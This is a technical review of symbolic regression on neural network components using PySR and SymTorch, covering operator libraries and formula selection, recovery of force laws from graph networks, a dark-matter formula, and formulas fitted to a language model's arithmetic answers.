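| `maxsize` | 30 | Excludes formulas with a total complexity above 30 |

The author advises using as few operators as possible and making the limits as strict as possible, except for `maxsize`, which should be slightly larger than the formula one hopes for, say 35 for a formula of 30, to give the search room to explore. The author would use sine without cosine, since cosine is a shifted sine, and would not include both a square and a general power. Bartlett and colleagues kept a redundant reciprocal in their exhaustive search. That is suitable for a program that tries every formula, but in PySR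 a redundant operator also makes every other operator less likely to be chosen.

Strict limits can also make formulas less accurate. Cox and colleagues allowed only arithmetic and the second, third and fourth powers, with nesting limits that ruled out nested powers above the eighth. Their formulas predicted the stiffness of nuclear matter poorly, and their neural networks did better. They suspect that ratios of polynomials may be unsuited to the task.

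### Picking one formula from the front

PySR can use a score to recommend a formula from the finished Pareto front. A formula's score is the decrease in the logarithm of the loss from the next simpler formula on the front, divided by the increase in complexity.

Tan and colleagues trained a graph network, which computes a message for each pair of particles, on an inverse-square force and published a front for it. The table shows the last five formulas for one number in the message. Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical separations, $r$ is the distance, $m_2$ is the mass of the particle exerting the force, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ from row to row.

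| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $a\,\Delta x/r^3 + b$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $a\,m_2\,\Delta x/r^3 + b$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $a(m_2 + 0.06)(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

For the formula at complexity 18, $-\ln(0.0128/0.0260)$ is 0.709, and dividing by the two extra units of complexity gives a score of 0.35. The next formula adds 0.06 to the mass but barely reduces the loss, so PySR selects the formula at complexity 18.

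The formula at 18 wins only narrowly, though. With a loss of 0.0132 instead of 0.0128, it would have scored lower than the formula at 16. The complexity assigned to each operator can also change the outcome. Going from 14 to 16 adds an addition and a variable, while going from 16 to 18 adds a multiplication and a constant. If the user had set the complexity of multiplication to 2, the same losses would have given the longer formula a score of 0.24, and the formula at 16 would have scored higher.

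PySR's default rule guards against this by considering only formulas whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then picking the one with the highest score. Here the cutoff is 0.0188, which leaves only the formulas at complexity 18 and 20. Tan et al. and Cox et al. both describe the rule without the cutoff, a version PySR offers as a separate option.

The cutoff matters most when a simple formula explains much of the data but not all of it. In the demonstration from PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the true formula $2.538\cos(x_3) + x_0^2 - 0.5$ has an infinite score because its loss is zero. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the outputs would raise every loss by about 0.1. The true formula's score would drop to 0.62, while $x_0^2$ would score 1.24, so the score alone would pick a formula with no cosine. The cutoff would exclude $x_0^2$ because its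 loss would be about 35 times the lowest.

But the cutoff can also exclude the right formula. If the true law has a loss of 0.010 and a longer formula reaches 0.006 by fitting the network's errors, the cutoff of 0.009 excludes the law, whatever its score. Something like this may have happened when Tan and colleagues distilled a language model's addition and the default setting rejected $x_0 + x_1$. The same problem can occur with nearly perfect data, where losses of $10^{-14}$ and $5 \times 10^{-15}$ may differ only by rounding error, but the first is twice the second and so misses the cutoff.

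Neither rule checks what a formula does between the data points. When Cox and colleagues selected formulas by lowest error alone, some had singularities (points where a denominator reaches zero) within the range of the data, and they rejected those by hand. They also ran the search 25 times and preferred formulas that appeared repeatedly.

An exact match is easy to recognize when the data contain no errors. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Singularities in Feynman Integrals via Machine Learning*, used PySR on numbers computed to 30 digits from integrals that physicists use to predict particle collisions. They knew that the answer could contain only logarithms and square roots, with the roots inside the logarithms, and restricted the search accordingly. In one case the loss fell from 0.89 at complexity 47 to $5.7 \times 10^{-29}$ at complexity 52, a score of about 13. The formula at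 complexity 52 was a rearrangement of the known answer.

A trained component seldom produces such a sharp drop in loss, because its outputs include the network's own errors. The selected formula for the inverse-square message still has about a seventh of the loss of a constant. The remaining loss could come from the network, an imperfect search or an operator missing from the library, and the score can't show which.

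### SymTorch: from component to formula and back

PySR needs a table of inputs and outputs. SymTorch produces this table from a component of a PyTorch network and can put the formula PySR finds back into the network.

The user wraps the component in a `SymbolicModel` and runs sample data through the whole network. During this run, SymTorch attaches a hook, a small function that PyTorch calls whenever the component runs, which copies the component's inputs and outputs into a table. The table therefore covers only the inputs that the component receives from the rest of the network on those samples.

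PySR runs a separate search for each output, so a component with 100 outputs needs 100 searches, and two outputs that follow the same law may get formulas in different forms. To reduce the number of searches, SymTorch can prune the component during training by gradually switching off the outputs that vary least.

Before the search, the user can replace the recorded inputs with quantities calculated from them, which can matter as much as the choice of operators. In the inverse-square experiment, Tan and colleagues supplied $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$ instead of the particles' coordinates. Their library had addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocal, exponential and logarithm, and the last two could take only a single variable or constant as input. No formula built from these operators equals $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$, so the search could not have found the exact force law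 from the coordinates alone.

The command `switch_to_symbolic` replaces the component with the formulas. SymTorch uses PySR's default choice, with its cutoff, unless the user specifies a complexity for each output. The formulas' constants stay fixed, but training signals can pass through them, so the surrounding layers can adjust. In an experiment on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, replacing the component raised the test error from 8.2 to 15.7, and further training of the surrounding layers reduced it to 12.7. Another command, `switch_to_block`, restores the original component.

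### What SymTorch's defaults favor

SymTorch's *API Reference* lists the default operators as addition, multiplication, reciprocal, sine and exponential. Sine and exponential each add 3 to a formula's complexity, and everything else adds 1. SymTorch keeps PySR's default size limit of 30 but raises the number of iterations to 400.

Polynomials and their ratios have the lowest complexity here. Subtraction is a little more complex than usual because $x - y$ becomes $x + (-1) \times y$, which has a complexity of 5 instead of 3. A cosine becomes $\sin(x + 1.571)$, which has a complexity of 6.

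The extra complexity assigned to the exponential can change which formula the user sees. If every operator counted as 1, the bell curve $e^{-x^2/2}$ would have a complexity of 6 and the similar curve $1/(1 + x^2/2)$ would have 8, so both could appear on the front. With SymTorch's settings, both have a complexity of 8, and the front can include only one of them. The curves almost coincide near zero, so if the component received only small inputs, a tiny difference in loss would determine which one appears.

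PySR's default library lacks logarithms, square roots and absolute values, and its formulas can at best approximate them over a limited range. Its formulas also can't have kinks, but many networks, including the graph networks of Tan and colleagues, use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A component made of these units computes a function with linear pieces that meet at kinks, so a default formula can match it exactly only within a single piece. This may be an advantage when looking for a smooth physical law, because the formula can't reproduce kinks that come from the network rather than the law. If the goal is to learn what the component computes, there is good reason to add ReLU, which PySR provides ready-made.

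SymTorch replaces its default settings one at a time, so a user who supplies a new list of unary operators keeps the default operator complexities unless they change those too. If the new list adds a logarithm, the logarithm has a complexity of 1 while the exponential still has a complexity of 3. Tan and colleagues set both to 3 in their force experiments.

### Is PySR "library-free"?

Tan and colleagues call PySR library-free, but this is true only in the sense that it doesn't need a list of finished terms, as SINDy does. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that PySR assumes nothing about the form of the answer beyond the chosen operators and the complexity limit.

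With terms $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ on its list, SINDy writes the rate of change of a variable as

$$\dot{x} = \xi_1\theta_1(x) + \xi_2\theta_2(x) + \dots + \xi_K\theta_K(x)$$

SINDy fits a weight $\xi_k$ to each term in a fixed list and pushes most of the weights to zero. It can't adjust a constant inside a term. For example, it can return $x/(x + 3.7)$, a curve that rises and levels off, as a single term only if someone has already put that expression on the list, including the 3.7. PySR can build the expression from addition, multiplication and reciprocal in six nodes and fit the 3.7 itself.

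But the choice of operators can rule out the right answer. For the Lorenz system, Tan and colleagues gave PySR addition, subtraction and multiplication, no unary operators, and a size limit of 35. These operators can only produce polynomials, which was enough because the Lorenz equations are polynomials. If the equations had contained a sine, PySR could not have found it with these operators, just as SINDy could not find a sine that wasn't on its list.

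SINDy's narrower list of terms can be an advantage. The Lorenz equations have no terms above the second degree, and three variables give only ten terms up to that degree, including the constant. In the experiment, the network received a linear mixture of the system's variables and learned its own linear coordinates, which leaves the highest degree at two. Yet two of the three formulas that PySR returned contain third-degree terms, such as $x_1x_2^2$, which may reflect errors in the network or in the search. SINDy could not have produced these terms with a list that stopped at the second degree, but someone would have had to know to set that limit.

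## Force laws recovered from graph neural networks

Particles that attract or repel one another are a favorite test for symbolic distillation. The researchers know the right formula, because they wrote the simulation, and they can choose a network whose structure resembles the physics. The usual choice is a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and links every pair. It predicts the acceleration of particle $i$ in three steps:

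1. For every other particle $j$, an edge model $\phi^e$ takes the properties of both particles, such as position, charge and mass, and outputs a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages to particle $i$.
3. A node model $\phi^v$ takes this sum and the properties of particle $i$, and outputs the acceleration.

With $v_i$ for the properties of particle $i$, the whole computation is

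$$\hat{a}_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\; \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Both models are ordinary multi-layer networks, and they are trained together until the predicted accelerations match the true ones. In Newtonian mechanics, an object's acceleration is also the sum of the pairwise forces on it divided by its mass, so the edge model might learn the force law even though the training data contain no forces. A symbolic search on the edge model would then return that law.

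### Why a message can stand for a force

Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument that the edge model should learn forces if its messages have the right number of components. Write $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ for the true force of particle $j$ on particle $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ for the message. Leave mass aside for now, so that a particle's acceleration equals the net force on it, and suppose that the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles. For a particle with many neighbors,

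$$\sum_j \mathbf{f}_{ij} = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_j \mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big)$$

and for a particle with a single neighbor, $\mathbf{f}_{ij} = \phi^v(v_i, \mathbf{e}_{ij})$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\sum_j \phi^v(v_i, \mathbf{e}_{ij}) = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_j \mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big)$$

So it makes no difference whether the node model processes the messages one by one and adds the results, or adds the messages first. A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that for a given receiver the node model multiplies the message by a matrix $A(v_i)$. If the message has as many components as the force, and the matrix has an inverse, then

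$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = A(v_i)^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}_{ij}$$

Each message component is then a weighted sum of the components of the force. An inverse-square force has size $1/r^2$ and points along the line between the particles, so its components are proportional to $\Delta x/r^3$ and $\Delta y/r^3$. The search should therefore find an expression like $(a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y)/r^3$, multiplied by the masses or charges. The weights $a$ and $b$ can take almost any values because the node model can undo the mixing.

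Real networks only partly meet these assumptions. Their predictions are imperfect, and they usually train on a fixed number of particles. If every particle has exactly three neighbors, the edge model can add a constant to each message and the node model can subtract three times that constant. This is why many recovered formulas end with an extra constant term.

The condition on the number of components matters more. If the message has 100 components and the force has two, infinitely many messages produce the same force, so a single component need not resemble the force. Because the matrix may depend on the receiver, the message can also differ from the force by any factor that depends only on the receiver's properties, such as its mass.

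### Forcing the messages to be compact

Cranmer and colleagues tested the argument on simulations of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions. They used six force laws: $1/r$, $1/r^2$, the forces from electric charges, springs and damped springs, and a force that switches off when two particles are less than 2 units apart. For each law they trained four versions of the network. The standard version has 100 message components and no constraint. The bottleneck version has one component per spatial dimension. The L1 version has 100 components but is penalized for the size of its messages, which pushes most components to zero. The KL version draws each component at random from a distribution that the edge model sets, and is penalized when that distribution departs from standard noise.

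They first checked how well a weighted sum of the true force components fits the strongest message components and then ran a symbolic search. The table covers four of the laws, each in two and three dimensions.

| Version | Fit to the true force ($R^2$) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | below 0.01 for charges, 0.98 to 1.00 otherwise | 6 of 8 |
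| KL | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The standard network failed every time, yet it predicted accelerations about as well as the bottleneck network. On two-dimensional springs, for example, its error was 0.047 and the bottleneck network's was 0.046. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that any single component computes the force.

The KL results look less secure than the others. The paper counts the three-dimensional spring as a success for the KL version, but its examples of failure include a formula for the same case, $0.57\Delta y + 0.32\Delta z$, which does not depend on distance. The two results may come from different programs, since the researchers used PySR for the count and Eureqa for most of the printed formulas.

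For two-dimensional springs and the L1 network, Eureqa returned a formula that, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, factors into

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big)$$

A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a force proportional to $r - 1$ in the direction $(\Delta x, \Delta y)/r$. Multiplying the two gives the same factor, $1 - 1/r$.

The force that switches off shows the effect of the operator library most directly. The search returned $0.15\,r\,\Delta y + 0.19\,r\,\Delta x$ for distances above 2 and zero otherwise, minus a constant of 0.038. It could find this formula only because the library had an if-then operator and comparisons. With arithmetic alone, it could at best have found a steep curve near the jump. The formula matches the law stated in the main text, a force that grows as $r^2$, but not the energy function in the paper's appendix, which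 implies a force proportional to $r - 1$.

The same approach works for energies. In one variant, the network computes an energy for each particle and each pair, and derives the motion from the slopes of the total. A pair's energy is a single number, so the message has the right size by design. For charged particles, the search returned

$$\frac{0.0019\,q_1q_2}{r} - 0.0112 - 0.00143\,q_1 - 0.00112\,q_1q_2$$

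The first term is the correct potential energy. The others don't depend on position, so they have no effect on the motion.

For comparison, the researchers ran Eureqa directly on the simulation data for six particles, without a network. Its formula for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted poorly and contained the coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not those of particle 2.

### A formula for dark matter

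In these tests, Cranmer and colleagues knew the law beforehand. They then tried a problem without a known answer, using a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity, which is how much denser its surroundings are than average, from the properties of nearby halos.

They trained an L1 network with 100 message components. Afterwards, one component varied with a standard deviation of about $10^{-2}$ and the other 99 with less than $10^{-8}$, so the search needed only one formula for the edge model and one for the node model. Combining the two gave

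$$\hat{\delta}_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,d_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat{\delta}_i$ is the predicted overdensity, $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088. A formula that the researchers had designed by hand, based on the total mass within 20 distance units, had an error of 0.121. A version of the search without masses found a similar formula, with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbor's mass, and an error of 0.120.

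The two mass formulas are more alike than they look, because the search found a cutoff much like the one in the hand-made formula. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so the fraction falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of distances. A neighbor 20% closer than the half-weight distance has 99% of the full weight, and one 20% farther away has about 2%. The search also set the cutoff distance. It could write the cutoff as a smooth expression because the library included a power operator with a fitted exponent.

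To test on held-out data, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form. The network had a lower error than the formula on the training data (0.063 compared with 0.081), but a higher one on the removed halos, where its error more than doubled while the formula's rose by only about a tenth. Because the removed halos came from the same simulation, the test shows how the formula performs in denser surroundings but not whether it would hold in a different universe.

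### Gravity from the solar system

In the simulated force experiments, the network received every particle's mass. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, withheld the masses and used the recorded motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour steps and kept the next three years for validation.

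The network also gives each body one trainable number and divides the body's summed messages by it, as in Newton's second law. The message from one body to another is always the exact opposite of the message in return, as in Newton's third law. These rules stop the edge model from learning accelerations. The Earth and the Moon pull on each other with equal force, but the Moon accelerates about 81 times as much, so the network can reproduce both motions only if the messages are forces and the trainable numbers are masses.

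After training, the learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus and Mercury, which have no moons. The researchers then ran PySR on 500 samples from the edge model, with a library of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The inputs were the learned masses, the displacement between two bodies and its length. The program tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score was Newton's law:

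$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

Replacing the edge model with this formula and refitting the masses reduced the average mass error to 1.6%. With the refitted masses, the formula predicted orbits as well as Newton's law does with the true masses. The network had been accurate enough to recover the form of the law, but its errors had distorted the first mass estimates.

Lemos and colleagues stress that recovering the law of gravity depended on Newton's second and third laws of motion and on the assumption that space looks the same in every direction. The network already contained these laws, and they taught it the assumption by rotating the data at random.

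### The SymTorch repetition

In 2026, Tan and colleagues repeated the simulated experiments with four particles in two dimensions and four laws: charges, springs, $1/r$ and $1/r^2$. They added a fifth version of the network, pruning, to the earlier four. It starts with 100 message components and switches off the least variable ones during training until two remain.

The operator library contained arithmetic, with a reciprocal in place of division, plus the exponential and the logarithm. Formulas were limited to a size of 25. PySR searched for formulas for two message components of each network, using 5,000 samples and 7,000 iterations. With four force laws and two components each, there were eight formulas per version. The bottleneck and pruning versions gave the correct form for all eight, the L1 version for six, and the KL and standard versions for four each.

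One of the bottleneck network's formulas for the spring law was

$$\Big(\frac{1}{r} - 0.9995\Big)(1.856\,\Delta x + 0.886\,\Delta y) + 0.032$$

which is again the displacement times $1 - 1/r$, with a constant factor and a change of sign.

The count includes imperfect formulas, and the researchers mark the defects. A pruning formula for charges has $(r + 0.036)\,r^2$ where the law has $r^3$. An L1 formula for the inverse-square law has $\Delta x + \Delta y + 0.435$ in the numerator, and the 0.435 has no counterpart in the law.

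Several other formulas contain only $\Delta x$ or only $\Delta y$. Such a formula can still be correct, because a weighted sum can have a weight of zero. But both of the standard network's formulas for springs contain only $\Delta y$, so they can't reproduce a horizontal force. Some of the network's other 98 components must have encoded the missing information, since it predicted accelerations about as accurately as the other networks.

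The standard network did better here than in 2020, when it recovered no force laws. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covered the strongest message component in two and three dimensions, and the networks of Tan and colleagues had three hidden layers in each model instead of two. In both experiments, compact messages made recovery reliable rather than occasional.

### The missing mass

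For the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws, the edge model learned accelerations instead of forces, so the formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered contain the sender's mass, $m_2$, but not the receiver's, $m_1$. Forces and accelerations fit the training data equally well, because the node model can either divide summed forces by $m_1$ or pass summed accelerations on unchanged. The derivation allows for this through $A(v_i)$, which can depend on any of the receiver's properties.

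The printed formulas for springs and charges also lack $m_1$, but in these cases the edge model computed forces, whereas for the other two laws it computed accelerations. A spring's force depends only on distance, and the receiver's mass enters only when the force is converted to an acceleration. In each case the model learned the version that doesn't use the receiver's mass, perhaps because a function of fewer variables is easier to learn.

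A formula for the edge model alone therefore can't show how a force depends on the receiver's mass. One remedy is to distill the node model as well. Another is to build the division by mass into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did.

### What the researchers supplied by hand

The edge model in the SymTorch experiment receives 12 numbers: the position, velocity, charge and mass of each of two particles. Tan and colleagues gave the symbolic search only seven inputs, replacing the four position coordinates with $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$ and dropping the velocities.

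Supplying the distance $r$ as an input made up for a gap in the operator library, which can't express a distance in terms of coordinates. Adding a power operator would not have been enough, because the inverse-square formula written with raw coordinates and powers has 29 nodes, and the size limit was 25. With $r$ as an input, the formula has a complexity of 18.

They also defined $r$ as the distance plus 0.01, because the simulator adds 0.01 to every distance to avoid dividing by zero. Someone studying an unknown system would not know about such a constant.

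The other two studies also supplied the distance as an input, but they depended on it to different degrees. Lemos and colleagues allowed only arithmetic operators, which could not have expressed Newton's law without the distance. Cranmer and colleagues supplied $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$, but their library included a power operator, so the search could in principle have built the distance itself, at a higher complexity.

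These inputs are physically reasonable. The training data included random shifts of all the particles together, so a well-trained network should depend only on relative positions. The researchers also used the same inputs for every law instead of tailoring them to each one. But all the tested laws depend on distance, and leaving out the velocities assumes that the force doesn't depend on them. If the edge model had learned a force with friction, symbolic regression couldn't have recovered the velocity dependence from these inputs with any set of operators.

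Once $r$ is supplied as an input, all four laws need only arithmetic and reciprocals. The exponential and the logarithm were unnecessary, and the logarithm could temporarily lead the search to a wrong formula. SymTorch's worked demonstration, *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, prints the candidates from a much shorter run on the spring law. About a tenth of the way through, the best formula at complexity 10 was $\log(r)\,(\Delta x + 0.71\,\Delta y)$. Both $\log r$ and the correct factor, $1 - 1/r$, are zero at $r = 1$ and have the same slope there, so they are hard to tell apart for particles near that distance. They also have the same complexity under the demonstration's settings. The search can therefore select $1 - 1/r$ only after generating it, and only because it is more accurate at other distances.

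### A transformer without a force law

Vafa and colleagues obtained the opposite result from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The network had no edge model and no built-in representation of pairs, sums or masses.

The researchers further trained the network to output the size of the force, using 9,000 systems of one planet and one star. They also included two labeled moments from each of 1,000 test systems, so that the network had some information about every test system. PySR then searched for a formula in terms of the true masses and distance, once for each of five random samples of 1,000 predictions. The researchers call these samples galaxies.

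| Sample | Recovered law (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45\big) \big/ \big(1/r + m_2\big)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that it had no short law. The five samples come from the same network and test set, so if its predictions had followed any simple formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$, the search should have found roughly that formula each time. The formulas also describe a force very poorly. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only vary between 0.54 and 1 before scaling, whereas the planets' masses alone make the true force vary by a factor of 10,000.

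The same search recovered Newton's law from the control predictor, so the operator library doesn't explain the failure. The library does explain why the wrong formulas look strange. A search limited to arithmetic operators, as in the solar system study, could not have returned nested cosines, but it would have returned some other wrong formula. Hand-supplied variables don't explain the difference between the two studies' results, because this search also received the distance and had to fit only the size of the force, not its direction.

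Missing information is a more serious possible explanation, but the two labeled moments largely rule it out. Unlike the control predictor, the transformer wasn't given the masses, which are needed to compute the force. A planet's mass is hard to infer from the positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. But anyone who knew Newton's law could work out the mass from one labeled moment. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the masses can be inferred from the positions. The search returned $m_1/e^r$, which is simpler but still wrong.

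The remaining differences are the architecture and the training. Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with that of Lemos and colleagues, whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in. But a graph structure alone isn't enough. In 2020, standard graph networks with the same data and the same three steps recovered no laws until the researchers restricted the messages. The two lines of research also distill different things. The graph network's edge model took part in every prediction during training, whereas the transformer's force output came from a later, separate round of training. The failure of that output therefore doesn't prove that no part of the original network computed something like a force.

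*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from February 2026, argues that a transformer can learn Newtonian mechanics if its training includes a few assumptions, none specific to gravity. One is spatial smoothness. When a network treats coordinates as 7,000 separate symbols, it has to learn from data which positions are close together, because neighboring positions start out as unrelated as distant ones. The other assumptions are continuity and locality in time, where locality means that the next position should depend mainly on the most recent ones.

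The test of locality is the most relevant to the missing force law. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that a transformer given a short context of past positions learns a Newtonian model based on local forces, while one given a long context learns a Keplerian model based on the geometry of the whole orbit. A Keplerian network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it without computing a force. In that case, searching the network for a force law would fail with any operator library.

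## Formulas recovered from other network components

Force laws are a favorable target for symbolic distillation because physicists already write them as short formulas. Tan and colleagues also applied SymTorch to a model of a chaotic system, networks that solve differential equations, a language model's arithmetic, and a language model's feed-forward layers. In the two language-model cases, nobody knows in advance whether a short formula exists.

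### Solutions of differential equations

In the first experiment, Tan and colleagues trained small networks on a differential equation and ten exact values of its solution, for three standard problems: heat spreading along a rod, a wave on a string with fixed ends, and a damped oscillator. The oscillator's ten points covered only the first 36% of the time interval, slightly more than one oscillation, so the network had to learn the rest of the solution from the equation. An identical network trained without the equation predicted much less accurately.

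The researchers used SymTorch's default library for the symbolic search and added cosine for the wave and the oscillator. The table shows the results, with the exact solutions in decimal form.

| Problem | Exact solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | $e^{-1.974t}\sin(3.142x)$ | $e^{-1.981t}\sin(3.144x)$ |
| Wave | $\sin(3.142x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t - 0.100)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

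The heat and wave formulas have the right form and nearly the right constants. The heat formula gives the rod's diffusivity, which sets how fast heat spreads, as $1.981/\pi^2 = 0.201$, compared with a true value of 0.200. The network's own trainable parameter for diffusivity ended up slightly further off, at 0.196.

The oscillator formula is approximately right. It lacks the phase shift of 0.100, and its lower frequency partly makes up for this, since $19.625t$ and $19.90t - 0.100$ are equal at about $t = 0.36$. But the formula has a velocity of −2 at $t = 0$, while the oscillator in the problem starts at rest. All three printed formulas have a complexity of 13. Adding the phase shift would have raised the oscillator formula's complexity to 15, and adding the factor 1.005 as well would have raised it to 17.

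Tan and colleagues knew the solutions beforehand and added cosine only for the two problems whose solutions contain it. This probably made little difference, because replacing the cosine with a shifted sine adds just two nodes. The choice of starting conditions mattered more. The heat solution is short because the rod's starting temperature is a single arch of a sine curve. For most other starting temperatures, the solution is an infinite sum of sines, and no formula built from these operators would equal it.

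### The Lorenz system in mixed coordinates

The Lorenz system has three variables, which change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - 2.7z$$

Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and turned the three variables into ten measurements, each a random weighted sum of the three. Their network compresses the ten measurements to three coordinates with a linear layer. A small ReLU network then computes the rates of change of these coordinates, and a second linear layer converts the three rates back into ten rates. The researchers distilled the ReLU network, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

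These operators can express the Lorenz equations in both their original coordinates and the network's. Training only requires the network's three coordinates to contain the right information, so each one can be any mixture of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Both products in the equations contain $x$, so in mixed coordinates each rate is still a product of two linear expressions plus linear terms. This fits into 31 nodes, and the search allowed 35, so it could represent the exact equations.

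The formulas that PySR returned don't look like the Lorenz equations, partly because mixing the coordinates changes all the constants, so even correct formulas would not contain the usual 10, 28 and 2.7. The formulas also contain errors, such as the spurious third-degree terms, at least partly because the ReLU network had fitted the rates imperfectly. Even so, simulating the formulas and converting the result back to the original coordinates gives the Lorenz system's familiar two-lobed shape.

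On the trajectory used for training, the formulas nearly doubled the network's error, and further training of the linear layers only partly reduced it. Even the highest error was small compared with the variance of the rates, which is about 8,600.

The order reversed on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, where both versions with formulas had substantially lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues show this result in a graph without listing the values. They suspect that the network had learned piecewise rules that suited only the one trajectory. The library may also have helped, because every candidate formula was a polynomial, like the Lorenz equations, which contain products of variables. A ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines outside its training data.

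If a formula can be more accurate than the network it came from, it does not simply describe that network. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025), which also extracts equations from networks trained on chaotic systems, calls symbolic regression a "sparsifying projection" of what the network learned. It tests the equations by simulating them and does not claim that the network itself is interpretable.

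### A language model's arithmetic

In the third experiment, Tan and colleagues treated the whole language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as a single component. They gave it written questions such as "What is 193 + 374?" and extracted the number from each answer. The tasks were three-digit addition, three-digit multiplication, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits. The operator library was SymTorch's default, and sine and exponential could take only a single variable or constant as input.

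As with addition, the correct formulas for multiplication and temperature conversion were on the Pareto front, but PySR selected longer ones. The formula for addition includes the term $1/(x_0 - 70.16)$, where $x_0$ is the first number. The one for multiplication is

$$x_1\Big(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\Big)$$

The extra terms may describe systematic errors of the model, as Tan and colleagues believe, or they may be by-products of an operator library that includes reciprocal and sine.

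The model never received a number below 100, so the constant 70.16 is not evidence that anything special happens near 70. From 100 to 999, the term falls smoothly to about a thirtieth of its initial value. At most, it describes an error that shrinks as the first number grows. The search had few other ways to write such a curve. It allowed only a single variable as the input to an exponential, which ruled out a decaying one like $e^{-0.01x_0}$, and $e^{x_0}$ is already about $10^{43}$ at $x_0 = 100$.

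The sine in the multiplication formula is harder to accept as a description of how the model multiplies. The fraction is very large when $\sin x_0$ is close to 0.053, which is true of four three-digit numbers: 132, 223, 842 and 933. Its absolute value is at least 90 for these four and below 4 for every other three-digit number. The sample may have contained at least one of the four, with a badly wrong answer, and the search may have reduced the loss by placing a spike there. If the sample contained none of them, the spikes are an accident.

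A control could show whether the reciprocals and sines describe a real pattern in the model's errors or only reflect the library. One would subtract the correct answers from the model's answers, shuffle the resulting errors among the questions, add them back to the correct answers and repeat the search. Shuffling destroys any relation between the errors and the numbers in the question. If the search still returned reciprocals and sines that reduced the loss by as much, the terms would reflect the library. If the original terms reduced the loss by more, and also predicted the model's errors on new questions, they would describe a real pattern. Their exact form would still depend on the library, so it would help to check whether a different library gives a correction with the same shape. Tan and colleagues print one selected formula per task and report no such test.

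For counting, by contrast, the correct formula, $x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_5$, takes only 11 nodes. Its absence from the front means either that the search missed it or that another formula of 11 nodes or fewer matched the model's answers at least as well, in which case the model's counts were not mostly correct. The selected formula omits the last two digits. Tan and colleagues mention proofs that transformers with limited numerical precision can't, in general, count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length, but those proofs can't explain errors on six-digit binary strings, of which there are only 64.

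*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fitted a formula to models' internal states. A formula that only relates questions to answers leaves open what happens inside the model. In the models the paper examined, the vector for a number lies on a helix, a curve that moves steadily in one direction while circling, so it encodes both the number's size and its position in repeating cycles. A cycle of length ten, for example, would track the last digit. To add $a$ and $b$, the models combine the helices for the two numbers into one for $a + b$. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the states better than a general-purpose approximation with 27 dimensions.

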